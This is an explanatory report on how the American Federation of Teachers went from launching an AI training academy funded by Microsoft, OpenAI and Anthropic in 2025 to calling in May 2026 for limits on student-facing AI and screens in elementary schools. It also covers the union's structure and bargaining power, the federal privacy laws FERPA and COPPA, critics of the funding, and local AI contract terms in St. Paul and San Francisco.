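# How the American Federation of Teachers moved from partnering with AI companies to restricting AI in classrooms

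## The union and its change of position in outline

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with nearly 1.9 million members, is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, after the National Education Association, which has 2.8 million. In July 2025 the AFT announced a training academy for teachers, the National Academy for AI Instruction, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell AI systems to schools and the public. In a speech on May 27, 2026, *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, the union's president, Randi Weingarten, called for elementary schools to stop using "student-facing" AI, meaning AI that pupils use themselves, such as a chatbot or a digital tutor. She also called for a ban on screens through second grade, when children are seven or eight, and a ban for students under 16 on companion chatbots, which simulate a human relationship.

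On the day of the speech, Sparks (2026) wrote in *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans* that a union that had wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies was now "pushing to close classroom doors to much student AI use." That is a fair account of what changed for pupils, but much less changed for teachers. The Academy kept training them to use AI, and the union kept negotiating with the companies that funded the Academy. Microsoft signed a binding privacy and safety agreement for schools in September 2026, and on November 9 the AFT (2026) announced a similar one with Anthropic.

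### How the union is built

The AFT was founded in 1916 and belongs to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. The AFT's *About Us* lists divisions for schoolteachers, school support staff, college faculty, government employees and nurses, so the union's membership figure includes people who do not teach.

Members typically join through one of more than 3,000 local unions. A local usually covers the staff of a single employer, which for schoolteachers is normally a school district, the local public body that runs a group of public schools and buys their technology. Under the AFT's *Constitution and Bylaws* (2024), as few as ten workers can apply for a local charter by paying a $25 fee, and three locals are normally enough to form a state federation. The New York City local, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), has about 200,000 members and is the AFT's largest affiliate.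 The state federation is New York State United Teachers. The UFT's president, Michael Mulgrew, also sits on the AFT's executive council, and the UFT joined the AFT in launching the Academy and in announcing the later agreements with Microsoft and Anthropic.

National officers have limited power over what a local does. A local's rules may not conflict with the national constitution, and the executive council can investigate a local or, in exceptional cases, put an administrator in charge of one that has failed to run proper elections or has lost or misused money. Those powers do not include writing a local's contract with its district. AFT Pennsylvania, a state federation, calls its locals "autonomous" in its draft constitution. A national plan on AI can therefore change classrooms only if a local, district or legislature agrees to act on it.

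The locals elect delegates by secret ballot, and the delegates meet in convention every two years to set national policy, which the president carries out. Between conventions, an executive council of the three top officers and 43 vice presidents runs the union. The plan of May 2026 began as a speech by the president and became convention policy only in July.

Weingarten taught social studies and civics at Clara Barton High School in Brooklyn and led the UFT before she led the AFT. Delegates first elected her national president in July 2008 and gave her a tenth two-year term in July 2026. The union has no term limits for its officers. Only Al Shanker, president from 1974 to 1997, has served longer (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*). Weingarten both launched the Academy and proposed the restrictions, so a change of leadership cannot explain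 the union's change of position.

### What a union can do about classroom technology

A teachers' union has no authority to ban a device or a program from a school. It can bargain, lobby and apply public pressure.

Bargaining means negotiating a joint contract for all the staff a local represents. State law governs bargaining for public schoolteachers. In most states, a district must negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions but may refuse to negotiate over much else, often including technology. A few states, including North Carolina, prohibit collective bargaining contracts for public employees. In its AI guidance, *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools* (2025), the AFT complained that older rules keep technology out of bargaining in some places. It argued that AI should become a mandatory subject, meaning one that employers must negotiate over.

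Where locals can bargain over AI, they have mostly sought protection for staff. The AFT's toolkit (2026), updated two days after Weingarten's speech, offers affiliates model contract language on shared decisions about AI policy, training, intellectual property, the right to audit AI systems, and job security. One contract win it lists, at Eastern Illinois University, bars layoffs of union-represented staff as a direct result of generative AI. The teachers' union in St. Paul, Minnesota, also recently added language on AI to its contract, and Weingarten expected the issue to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" in 2026. A clause that keeps eight-year-olds from using a digital tutor would probably be harder to win, since districts tend to treat curriculum and teaching materials as their own decision.

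The union therefore has to rely on persuasion for much of the May plan. It endorses candidates, campaigns for them and lobbies legislatures, and in July 2026 its delegates approved a commitment to advocate for the plan's restrictions. From September 2026 the union also had private contracts with AI companies, whose terms a district can add to its own agreements, but only if it asks. Education Week (2026) reported that at the briefing on the Microsoft agreement, Weingarten promised to "keep fighting" for federal and state governments to set legal standards as well.

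### Who does decide

The US Constitution does not mention education, and states hold most of the authority over it. They set learning standards and graduation requirements, and they can impose a rule on every public school within their borders. The obvious precedent is mobile phones, which at least 38 states had restricted or banned in school by May 2026, according to an Education Week count that Sparks cited.

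States leave the daily running of schools to roughly 13,000 districts, which choose software, sign the contracts and write the rules for its use. A single district can therefore go further than its state. ABC News' *NYC, the nation's largest school district, bans AI for students* (2026) reported on September 2, 2026, that New York City would bar students from using AI through eighth grade in the coming school year. The ban covers student-facing generative AI, which produces text or images on request. Mayor Zohran Mamdani could announce the policy because the mayor controls New York's school system, whereas most districts would need a school board vote. Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that the city had still not made clear which tools the ban covered, days before classes began.

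The federal government supplies about a tenth of school funding, and federal law forbids the Department of Education from directing what schools teach. But Washington can attach conditions to its money, regulate AI companies, and try to stop states from regulating them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year block on state AI laws, but the Senate removed the block by 99 votes to 1. Weingarten cited the attempt, and wrote that "No one is going to help us but us," in a July 2025 AFT email that explained to members why the union was going into business with AI companies.

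### Two federal privacy laws

Two existing federal laws already cover some of what happens when a pupil types into a chatbot at school.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA, governs student records at schools that take federal education money. An education record is one that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. Parents may inspect their child's records and ask for corrections, and a school generally needs their written consent before it discloses identifiable information from them. These rights pass to the student when they turn 18 or enter college.

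Most classroom software depends on an exception to the consent rule. A school may treat an outside company as a "school official" and share records without asking parents, if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over how the company uses and maintains the records. Much then depends in practice on the contract between district and company. The Department of Education can withhold a school's funding, but the Supreme Court held in 2002, in *Gonzaga University v. Doe*, that individuals cannot sue under the law. These limits are the background to Mulgrew's claim, in the AFT announcement of the Microsoft agreement, that the new terms let districts end contracts and seek damages.

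The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires commercial websites and apps that are aimed at children under 13, or that knowingly collect their personal information, to tell parents what they collect and get verifiable parental consent first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, enforces the law alongside state attorneys general. The FTC has long allowed schools to consent in parents' place, provided the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes. Under amendments the agency adopted in 2025, a company also needs separate consent before it discloses a child's information to a third party for training AI. COPPA doesn't cover children 13 or older, so it doesn't protect a typical ninth-grader.

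"HIPAA and FERPA never envisioned the advent of AI," Weingarten said in September 2026 (HIPAA is the federal health-privacy law). She is right that both laws came before today's AI products, but an AI company that handles records for a district must still follow FERPA's limits, like any other contractor. The larger gap is that neither FERPA nor COPPA addresses the questions behind the May plan: whether a chatbot helps or harms a child's learning, and whether a seven-year-old should be using one.

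### Before the Academy, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Weingarten has said the union began its internal work on AI then. In October 2023, Fortune reported that 76% of primary and secondary school educators had never used AI for their own work. Weingarten told the magazine that teachers saw AI's potential to cut paperwork and help children, and that they wanted guardrails.

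The AFT's first formal tie to a technology company came through the AFL-CIO. On December 11, 2023, Microsoft (2023) announced a partnership with the federation, the first between a labor organization and a technology company to focus on AI. It aimed to inform union leaders and workers about AI, bring workers' views into the technology's development, and help shape policy. The AFT's dealings with Microsoft grew out of this partnership.

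In 2024 the union published the first version of its "Commonsense Guardrails", written by a committee of educators. At the launch the AFT also announced more than $200,000 in grants for projects, most of them on AI, in 11 school districts. One grant went to the UFT for a project in which teachers would use an AI program to help students retain what they had learned, and students would teach their peers to use AI "effectively and responsibly". At its convention that summer, the union passed a resolution on AI that covered benefits and risks and called for strong oversight by educators.

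The guardrails are based on a set of core values, and the 2024 launch announcement lists six. Safety and privacy come first. The others are to keep contact between people at the center of learning, leave teaching decisions to teachers, make schooling fairer, strengthen democracy, and teach students to use technology responsibly and in a balanced way. The AFT misdated part of the list in its September 2026 announcement, which attributes nine principles to the 2024 document.

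A March 2025 update added the other three, which cover responsible and innovative use by students, shared responsibility among everyone involved (including technology companies), and environmental sustainability.

The updated text is the best record of the union's position just before the Academy, and it is more open to student use of AI than the later plan. Certified teachers were to decide "when, whether and how" to use technology, and to tell students whether they could use AI fully, partly or not at all for each assignment. The text presents adaptive learning platforms, which adjust the difficulty of tasks as a pupil works, as a way to keep students engaged. The union did ask for tools that suit a student's age, and it already wanted less habitual screen time, more handwritten work and even a weekly day without technology, but it set no minimum grade for AI use. In 2025, a fourth-grade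 teacher could have cited the guardrails to support using a digital tutor. The May 2026 plan would take that choice away. It would still let older students use AI under a teacher's supervision for work like that of the 11th- and 12th-graders in Rhode Island who, according to the guardrails, used ChatGPT to plan an event venue.

The union and Microsoft also ran joint symposiums on AI. The first, a two-day event in Chicago in August 2024, brought together 200 educators and school staff with software developers, researchers and representatives of students and parents. A Microsoft manager there promised educators "a seat at the table", the AFT (2024) reported. A year later, Weingarten used the same phrase to describe the union's aims in *AFT's Randi Weingarten on Kids' Screen Time, AI, and Engaging Conservatives*, an interview with Sparks (2025). The second symposium took place in Washington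 on July 24, 2025, although Weingarten had spoken of symposiums "over the last two summers" when she launched the Academy on July 8. According to the AFT's account of the Washington event, she already cited social media as a warning of what technology could do to children, and concluded that the union should get involved early.

### Dates, July 2025 to November 2026

- July 8, 2025: The AFT and UFT announce the Academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The AFT gives its goal as 400,000 educators in five years.
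- July 24, 2025: The AFT holds its second AI symposium, in Washington.
- May 27, 2026: Weingarten presents the ten-point plan at the National Press Club in Washington.
- June 3, 2026: Weingarten tells education reporters that the Academy's goal is to be neither a "cheerleader" for AI nor a "detractor", according to the AFT's *In the AI revolution, who gets to lead the nation's classrooms?* (2026).
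- July 2026: Convention delegates adopt the plan as union policy and re-elect Weingarten.
- September 2, 2026: News outlets report New York City's ban on student-facing generative AI through eighth grade.
- September 9, 2026: The AFT, UFT and Microsoft announce the National AI Safety and Privacy Standard. Anthropic and OpenAI have not yet signed, Fortune (2026) reports.
- November 1, 2026: Start date for Microsoft's offer of the Standard's protections to every US school district, under Microsoft's *AI Safety and Privacy Standard Fact Sheet*.
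- November 9, 2026: The AFT and UFT announce their binding agreement with Anthropic.

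## The 2025 training academy and the case for working with AI companies

The idea for the Academy came from Roy Bahat, who heads Bloomberg Beta, a venture capital fund that invests in AI start-ups, and belongs to the AFT as a lecturer at the University of California, Berkeley. He had studied the training centers that unions run for construction and culinary workers. In January 2025, at a conference on labor and technology in Las Vegas, he proposed a similar center for teachers to Weingarten and Rob Weil, the AFT's director of research, policy and field programs, according to *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical history of the union's technology deals. On June 10, Weingarten, Mulgrew and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed an agreement to launch the Academy; a photograph of the signing appears in OpenAI's *Working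 with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025). The public launch was on July 8 at UFT headquarters in Manhattan.

### The money

Microsoft pledged $12.5 million over five years. OpenAI pledged $10 million over the same period, with $2 million of that in engineering support, computing access and technical guidance instead of cash. Anthropic pledged $500,000 for the first year, and the $23 million total includes no Anthropic funding for later years. Microsoft and OpenAI account for about 98% of the total.

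The $23 million comes to less than $58 for each of the 400,000 teachers the academy aims to reach, about a tenth of the US teaching workforce. It also has to pay for the Manhattan center and, if the union meets its goal, at least two more hubs elsewhere. The sum is small for the companies. Microsoft's share comes out of a $4 billion program of AI training, research and free tools. Alex Kotran, who runs the nonprofit AI Education Project, called the companies' contribution "symbolic at best" in The 74's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025).

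### Who runs it and who writes the courses

At the launch, the AFT said it would lead the Academy together with "a coalition of public and private stakeholders". It did not list the coalition's members or say whether the funders would have a vote. Bahat was the only board member it named, and he was still the only one publicly known that August. The contracts with the companies were not public either. Day-to-day control looks clearer, because the Academy's director, Vincent Pilato, also directs the UFT Teacher Center, the New York local's training arm.

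The union became more specific about who would write the curriculum. In July 2025 it credited "leading AI experts and experienced educators", which could have included the companies' staff. By October, according to Gecker's Associated Press report *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025), the terms were that educators, not the funders, would design and lead the sessions, the union would own the resulting materials, and trainers would use tools from several companies. The National Education Association set similar terms for a much smaller Microsoft grant of $325,000, with which it hoped to train at least 10,000 members in a year.

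The companies have still taken part in training sessions. On July 7, 2025, the day before the launch, about 200 New York teachers attended a workshop that previewed the program. *OpenAI and Microsoft bankroll new AI training for teachers*, Singer's article for the New York Times, reports that a Microsoft presenter opened with a video featuring Minecraft, a game Microsoft owns. The teachers then wrote emails and lesson plans with Khanmigo, an AI assistant for schools that Microsoft supports, and with Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot.

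An AFT workshop in San Antonio that September offered a wider choice of tools. About 50 teachers spent three hours with ChatGPT, Copilot, Khanmigo, Colorín Colorado and Google's Gemini, although Google had not contributed to the Academy. At UFT headquarters in March 2026, another 50 or so learned to build AI "agents", which carry out multi-step tasks, such as drafting a letter to parents that follows district rules and suggests next steps. In *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*, Sparks (2026) found teachers training other teachers there, with "limited support from developers".

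By May 2026 the courses also showed teachers how to redesign lessons so that students who might use AI would still have to find their own answers, according to AFT's *Teachers News* (2026). Some teachers at a workshop that month told Education Week (2026) that they liked AI for planning but feared its effect on students' thinking.

### How many teachers it has trained

Neither the union nor the companies appear to have published a running total of people trained. Reaching 400,000 in five years would take an average of 80,000 a year. The three workshops described above drew about 300 people in total. A photo caption in Sparks's March 2026 report called that month's event the Academy's "first training session", though the AFT had promised that instruction would begin in fall 2025.

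The total is certainly higher than those 300. The Academy also teaches online, and in UFT's *AI academy launches* Pilato said that Teacher Center coaches would pass the training on to educators in more than 200 schools. But in June 2026 the AFT was still citing its target rather than the number of teachers trained. Without that number, or any public evaluation of what teachers do differently afterwards, outsiders can't tell whether the program is on course.

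### What "a seat at the table" means

Unions use "a seat at the table" to mean having a say in a decision while it is being made, rather than protesting afterwards. The AFT has applied the phrase to several kinds of decisions. In the union's 2024 convention resolution, *Artificial Intelligence*, delegates asked for "a union seat at the table" when governments and other bodies write and carry out AI policy. At the Chicago symposium that August, members wore T-shirts with the slogan above the words "collective bargaining", which refers to negotiations with employers.

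In the July 2025 Education Week interview, the seat at the table was in discussions of education policy and technology generally. When Sparks asked Weingarten how she was reaching people who disagreed with her, she talked about conservative teachers and schools in Ohio and Texas, and did not mention AI companies. In May 2026, Sparks described the seat more narrowly as one with AI developers. That did not match the interview, but it was a reasonable description of the National Academy for AI Instruction. On its website, the Academy explains its work with technology companies by saying that educators must be "at the table, not on the menu". Weingarten also told Singer that one of her main goals was to give teachers some input into how companies develop AI for education.

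Giving input is much weaker than bargaining, since Microsoft and OpenAI, unlike most school districts, had no duty to negotiate with the union. The AFT promised "feedback cycles" that would use classroom experience to improve the tools, but its launch announcement included no commitment from any company to change a product if teachers objected to it.

### Weingarten's argument

Weingarten reasoned that AI would come to schools whether teachers wanted it or not, and that teachers who ignored it would leave others to decide how schools used it. Nobody in government was offering to pay for teachers' training, so she concluded that the union should take the companies' money and keep control of what the courses taught.

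The evidence that AI was coming anyway was good, at least for adults. "AI is already in our schools," Weingarten wrote in the AFT's launch-day email (2025). In a Gallup survey reported by K-12 Dive, six in ten teachers had used an AI tool for work in the 2024–25 school year, and nearly a third used one at least weekly. New York City's schools had banned AI early on and reversed the ban within months. Teenagers, too, could open a chatbot on their own phones. None of this showed that AI was bound to reach six-year-olds in class, where schools choose the software. The May 2026 plan separated young children from teachers and older students, which the 2025 argument had not done. Even then, Weingarten told reporters that AI "is here to stay", according to Chalkbeat's *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026).

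Her fear of losing control came from experience with earlier technology. On a January 2024 panel quoted in *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*, she said that technology companies had tried to replace teachers about 20 years before, failed, and then realized they needed educators to make money. She concluded that the union should help design the tools and work with people "even if you don't like them". At the Academy's launch, she described the choice as "chasing" AI or trying to "harness" it. She wanted it to work like a GPS, with the teacher driving, and not like a driverless car running teachers over.

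A union can also keep control without a partnership, by bargaining for limits or lobbying for a law. Audrey Watters, a writer critical of education technology, argued that unions "should be one of the ways in which workers resist" the industry's plans, The 74 reported. Weingarten answered this kind of objection partly by arguing that teachers who do not understand the tools will not know what to ask for.

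The claim about money was the easiest to challenge. "There is no one else who is helping us with this," she told Gecker, adding that the union had approached the companies, not the reverse. The Trump administration had frozen nearly $7 billion in school funding, closed the Education Department's technology office and asked companies to pay for AI education. Yet 48% of districts had already trained teachers on AI by fall 2024, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a RAND finding cited in *Microsoft, OpenAI Partner With AFT to Train Teachers on AI* (Klein, 2025). Only 39% of high-poverty districts offered training, compared with 67% of low-poverty ones.

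The union also had its own money. In the year to July 2024 it collected $220 million in dues, ran a $3 million surplus and held $60 million in investments, according to the Labor Department filings cited in *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25*. The Academy's $23 million works out at $4.6 million a year, about 2% of those dues but more than the surplus. The AFT could probably have paid for a similar program by spending less elsewhere or drawing on its investments, though members might reasonably have preferred that Microsoft bear the cost.

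The rest of the argument depends on the union's control of the training content. Weingarten went to OpenAI as well as Microsoft partly so that training would not depend on one company's products. Weil said the union would deal only with developers who accepted this neutrality, and that the relationship "can't be about product selling". The Academy tells members on its website that the AFT "retains full control over content and messaging".

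### The 2025 objections

Many critics thought the companies were trying to win future customers. Trevor Griffey, a labor lecturer at UCLA and a vice president of an AFT local for University of California lecturers and librarians, told Singer that the deal was a "long-game investment" in young people's brand loyalty. Alex Sarlin, co-host of a podcast on the education technology industry, called it "a land-grab moment". He thought Google had less need to join because so many schools already used its Chromebooks and classroom software.

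The companies could also expect help with their products. In Chalkbeat's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025), Microsoft's Gerry Petrella said that technology companies would benefit by "co-creating" and improving products with educators' feedback. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins University's business school, asked, "Who's training who?" She thought that what teachers revealed about their work would be valuable to the developers. Weingarten counted this same feedback as influence. Teachers might get better tools from it, and the companies would get market research from the products' intended users.

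AI companies still benefit commercially when the courses are neutral between products. A teacher who tries Gemini, ChatGPT and Copilot in one afternoon is under less pressure to choose Copilot, but is still learning to use chatbots. Kotran said the union's involvement also helps because districts often do not know whether union contracts will let teachers attend a training course, and the AFT's backing makes that easier to settle. That also helps companies that want to reach teachers. Still, the Academy had barely started in July 2025, and its critics had no evidence that it had led any district to buy anything.

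Other critics worried about the union's independence. Watters called an academy that teaches Microsoft tools a "storefront". Lois Weiner, a retired education professor and UFT member, rejected the union's favorite metaphor, saying, "We aren't sitting at the table. We're the meal." The Next Web's *How Google, Microsoft and OpenAI came to shape what US children learn* quotes her in a summary of later reporting by Singer, who compared the July workshop to seminars drug companies run for doctors.

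The AFT had faced a similar problem with the Gates Foundation, from which it took more than $7.3 million between 2009 and 2014. It ended the relationship after members objected to the foundation's approach to schools. Opponents of working with AI companies can point to the serious distrust this money caused inside the union, while supporters can point to the union's ability to give it up.

A few objections concerned what teachers most needed to learn. Benjamin Riley, founder of the think tank Cognitive Resonance, wanted the union to focus on how children learn. Zarek Drozda of Data Science 4 Everyone, a coalition that promotes data science education, welcomed the investment but wanted courses to cover how the models work and when they go wrong. Matt Miller, a Spanish teacher in Indiana who writes books for teachers, complained that company training usually barely covers "cognitive offloading",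 students' habit of letting a tool do their thinking. Weingarten would soon make the same complaint, and the lesson-redesign work of 2026 at least partly addressed it.

Weingarten did not deny the conflict of interest. She told Singer that some of the companies were "in it for profit" and that their goals and the union's were "fundamentally different". Her main defense, which she gave to Sparks in May 2026, was that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the training curriculum, though they had been slower to accept the union's privacy terms.

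Her statement deserves some weight because she called for restrictions on AI in the same speech and had little reason to flatter the companies. But she was also defending a deal she had made, and no outside body appears to have checked her claim. The companies could also have influenced the training without dictating the syllabus. Microsoft staff spoke at the sessions in July 2025 and March 2026, and a caption in Gecker's report described the San Antonio workshop as "a Microsoft AI skilling event". The May plan is better evidence of the union's independence, because a union that spoke for AI companies would be unlikely to ask elementary schools to stop using student-facing AI. The plan also called for teacher training and safety research independent of AI developers, which suggests that Weingarten regarded the 2025 arrangement as second best.

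### Weingarten's own doubts in July 2025

The interview with Sparks appeared on July 28, less than three weeks after the launch. Asked what teachers most urgently needed to understand about AI, Weingarten answered "Privacy". She said federal regulation should already have dealt with it, and that it was unfair to leave it to individual teachers because they "don't have the power to control this". She wanted agreements with the companies on privacy, safety and ethics, and named collective bargaining as another remedy. The union had therefore announced the partnership before it had the privacy protections she considered most urgent. She also said her new book contract barred anyone from using the text to train AI.

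She was less definite about screens. She said schools would have to "start revisiting" their reliance on them, such as for interim exams that students now take on computers, and she expected some "de-linking from screens", one step at a time. But she thought phones, with their deliberately addictive features and algorithms, were a larger problem than classroom computers. Ten months later she proposed removing computers from the youngest grades too, including for online tests, unless a school had a compelling reason such as a child's disability.

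## Events and pressures between July 2025 and May 2026

On August 11, 2025, Weingarten spoke at an AI industry conference in Las Vegas. She expected no federal rules for AI in schools and thought regulation would come "state by state." Meanwhile, the union would ask companies directly to accept some baseline rules, such as data privacy agreements. She said it had approached only companies it thought would understand that teachers stand in for parents. According to Route Fifty's *Teachers union looks to states and industry for AI regulation* (2025), her fears included insecure chatbots, deepfakes and a loss of critical thinking. "We're really concerned about people and kids' thinking," she told the audience, adding, "We're not worried about being replaced."

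Five weeks after she launched the Academy, Weingarten was already worried about AI's effect on children's thinking, which later became a main argument for the May plan. She had not yet concluded that schools should limit students' use of AI.

### Autumn 2025 and the December executive order

The union's public position changed little that autumn. In October Weingarten was still defending the partnership to the Associated Press, and the teachers Gecker met at the San Antonio workshop were mostly enthusiastic. Gabriela Aguirre, who teaches first grade in two languages, repeatedly called the tools "amazing" and planned to make illustrated flashcards with them. Celeste Simone, a middle school teacher of English learners, doubted she could go back to working without AI. However, a high school English teacher asked whether AI would replace teachers. Aguirre and Simone were mainly talking about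 preparing materials, which the May plan would not restrict, so their enthusiasm conflicts with the plan less than it might seem to.

On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, a few months after California passed several (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). Weingarten called the order "outrageous and likely illegal." According to the AFT, it allowed the federal government to sue states that regulate AI and withhold grants from them.

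Her statement is good evidence of where the union stood halfway between the Academy and the speech. She said AI should be used as a tool and that students deserved "classrooms where AI supports learning." She cited Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of how technology companies should work with communities. But she also said that a generation of children had become "isolated, distracted and addicted to devices because adults failed to act," and she praised Australia for its new rules on children's use of social media. In December she used this comparison with social media to argue for letting states regulate AI. By May she was calling classroom technology "a huge experiment on kids," as Sparks reported, and arguing on that basis that some of it should be kept away from young children altogether.

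### Leaving X in January 2026

The AFT left X, Elon Musk's social media platform, in January 2026. Grok, X's built-in chatbot, had been posting realistic images of women, and sometimes minors, in bikinis or in degrading or violent poses. The union cited "sickening" images of children in various states of undress, according to Republic World's *Teachers Union Leaves Elon Musk's X Over Sexualised AI Images of Children* (2026), which drew on a Reuters interview with Weingarten.

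Weingarten's own post on January 13 gave a broader reason. In the text quoted by Nelson (2026), in *Randi Weingarten quits X over platform's 'disinformation,' accuses site of spreading hate*, she wrote that X had become a platform for "hate, disinformation & manipulation" and did not mention Grok or children. She had also told Reuters that extremists and trolls had been degrading the site since Musk bought it in 2022. The images therefore seem to have been the last of several reasons she left.

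The protest required fairly little sacrifice from the union, since Musk's companies had no part in the Academy. The episode gave the union a vivid example of an AI product harming children, but Weingarten did not mention it when she later explained what led her to the May plan.

### A sharper tone in spring 2026

The AFT's language changed after March 25, when the first lady, Melania Trump, appeared with a humanoid robot at a White House summit and promoted the idea of robot teachers. The previous August, Weingarten had told a technology audience that teachers were not worried about being replaced. The AFT titled its response to the summit a statement on Melania Trump's "Push to Replace Teachers with Robots," and Weingarten said the first lady had "said the quiet part out loud," though she still allowed that the technology might be helpful as a tool.

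Weingarten (2026) went further in *Melania Trump’s robot reveals what this administration really thinks of children*, a May 6 opinion piece in Fortune. She accused the administration of treating children as a market, attacked what she called the "AI-first" model of education, and asked for investment "in smaller classes, not bigger screens." But her remedies were still those of 2025: guardrails for AI and social media, and help for teachers in using technology that "supplements, rather than supplants" their expertise. She also wrote approvingly of a New York member who trains special education teachers at the Academy.

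The article proposed no minimum grade for AI or screens, but a speech three weeks later proposed both. The ten-point plan very likely existed in some form by the time of the article, so Weingarten may have been saving it for the National Press Club. The tone of the public statements hardened from December onward, mostly toward the White House and the companies allied with it, but the policy on students' use of AI did not change publicly until May 27.

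### Weingarten's account of what changed her mind

Weingarten described her change of mind in a June 21 column, AFT's *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (2026). She wrote that her unease turned into "outright alarm" during a conversation with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt at the AFT's book club. She then read research, talked with parents and educators, and looked into her own grandchildren's experiences, all of which she said "culminated" in the plan.

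The column is the most direct evidence of her motives, but she wrote it almost a month after the speech, when she had good reason to present the plan as the product of study and listening. The dates also complicate her account. She spoke with Haidt on August 24, 2025, at an event that the Albert Shanker Institute (2025), which Weingarten also heads, advertised as a discussion of phone-free schools, play and sleep. If she became alarmed then, she still publicly supported AI in classrooms for the next nine months. This is possible, since she describes a long period of reading and talking afterward, but the conversation can't explain why the restrictions came in May.

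Her account supports the general claim that parents and educators influenced her. She doesn't identify any parents' group, school district, local union or survey, so a claim that any one of them influenced her needs other evidence.

### Pressure from members

Some of the union's trainees were uneasy about AI, including teachers at the Academy's May 2026 workshop. *Will AI Help or Overwhelm Students?* (Shen, 2026) describes their doubts, then says the AFT's view was "evolving, too," and points to Weingarten's speech. It does not claim that the teachers' doubts led to the union's new position. The workshop was held in the same month as the speech, so it probably came too late to shape the plan, though teachers may well have voiced the same doubts at earlier sessions.

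Demand for the Academy's courses is a better sign of what members wanted. Weingarten wrote in her June column that the most popular class was about critical thinking and cognitive offloading. It teaches teachers how to preserve the "productive struggle" of working through a problem when students use AI. The union would have seen this demand directly and could have responded to it. But Weingarten gave no enrollment figures, did not say when the class became popular, and mentioned it to show the value of the Academy, not to explain the restrictions. Teachers may also have taken the class without wanting a ban, perhaps because they expect students to use AI whatever the school decides.

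Sari Beth Rosenberg, who teaches US history at a New York City high school, told Sparks on the day of the speech that students who rely on AI for critical thinking are "never going to have it." But she also wanted the union to work with the companies and wanted schools to teach children how to use AI.

In February and March 2026, the EdWeek Research Center surveyed 596 teachers, school leaders and district leaders. Langreo and Prothero (2026), in *Nation's 2nd Largest District Moves to Limit Student Screen Use*, reported that 61% of those who worked for public school districts thought most parents believed schools used too much technology, while 37% thought parents found the amount "just right." Majorities believed that educational technology harmed students' social and emotional development, mental health and classroom behavior, but a majority also believed that it made students more engaged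 and helped them master content and skills.

These answers are weak evidence of pressure on the AFT. The survey mixed teachers with administrators, and the reported results covered technology in general, not AI. The 61% figure is educators' guess about what parents think. The earlier Gallup finding that most teachers had used AI for work fits the union's decision to leave teachers' use alone, but it is little evidence on whether an eight-year-old should have a digital tutor. Weingarten could have used the 2026 results to support screen limits, and a critic could have used them to defend classroom laptops. Neither survey shows that members pushed her toward the plan.

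### What locals were bargaining for

Local unions had begun to bargain over AI well before the speech, but mostly over jobs and teachers' professional judgment. The local in St. Paul, Minnesota, reached a tentative deal in August 2025 on two-year contracts for about 4,000 teachers, assistants and other school staff, according to The Union Advocate's *St. Paul educators reach tentative deal, shift focus to levy campaign* (2025). These appear to be the contracts whose AI terms the AFT later promoted in *Bargaining for the future*.

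The dispute there became serious when the district's human resources director could not promise that no jobs would be lost to AI. The local's president, Leah VanDassor, also objected to a phonics program with a required AI component. Teachers had to enter the results of spelling tests, and the software grouped pupils by their errors and suggested lessons. One teacher complained to VanDassor that teachers should do this work themselves, using what they know about the children.

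VanDassor called Rob Weil, who had helped set up the Academy and was now its chief executive. He sent "pages and pages and pages" of suggested contract language, based partly on the AFT's guardrails. The local first proposed barring the district from cutting anyone's job, hours or pay because of AI. It settled for a narrower promise not to eliminate staff as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting the technology. "We got our foot in the door," VanDassor said, but she acknowledged that the district can still use AI instead of replacing someone who retires.

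The local did better on other points. The contract gives teachers a direct part in choosing, introducing and assessing new tools. It also bars the district from disciplining educators, transferring them against their will or declining to renew their contracts based solely on AI-generated data.

None of the terms in the AFT's account limits what pupils may do with AI, and the influence ran from the national union to the local, so St. Paul is poor evidence that locals pushed Weingarten into the May plan. It does show that, months before the speech, the head of a training program funded by AI companies was also supplying contract language to restrain AI use. Philadelphia's teachers accepted weaker terms in August 2025, when they and their district agreed to form a joint committee to study the uses and effects of generative AI, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

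### San Francisco's OpenAI contract

The San Francisco case involved OpenAI, one of the Academy's funders. On January 22, 2026, a school district official signed an order for up to 12,000 users of ChatGPT Edu, the company's product for educational institutions. The school board was not due to vote on the contract until February 10. The district had put it on the board's consent calendar, a list of items that members usually approve together without debate, and had blacked out the price.

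Mission Local (2026) reported that the district took the item off the agenda by the morning after board members questioned the redactions. The district would not explain why and maintained that the proposal would cost it nothing. San Francisco Public Press reported that another California district, San Bernardino, had agreed to pay OpenAI $19 per user per month. At that price, San Francisco's 12,000 accounts would have cost about $2.7 million a year.

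All this happened days before a threatened strike by United Educators of San Francisco, which belongs to both the AFT and the National Education Association. Pay and health care were the main issues, but the union also wanted rules on AI. In its 2023–24 contract talks, it had asked for limits on AI in the classroom, protection against job losses, and a requirement that the district discuss the educational effects of AI tools before deploying them. In early 2026, the union still considered those demands unresolved. SFUSD (2026) announced that the district and the union had reached a tentative two-year agreement on February 13.

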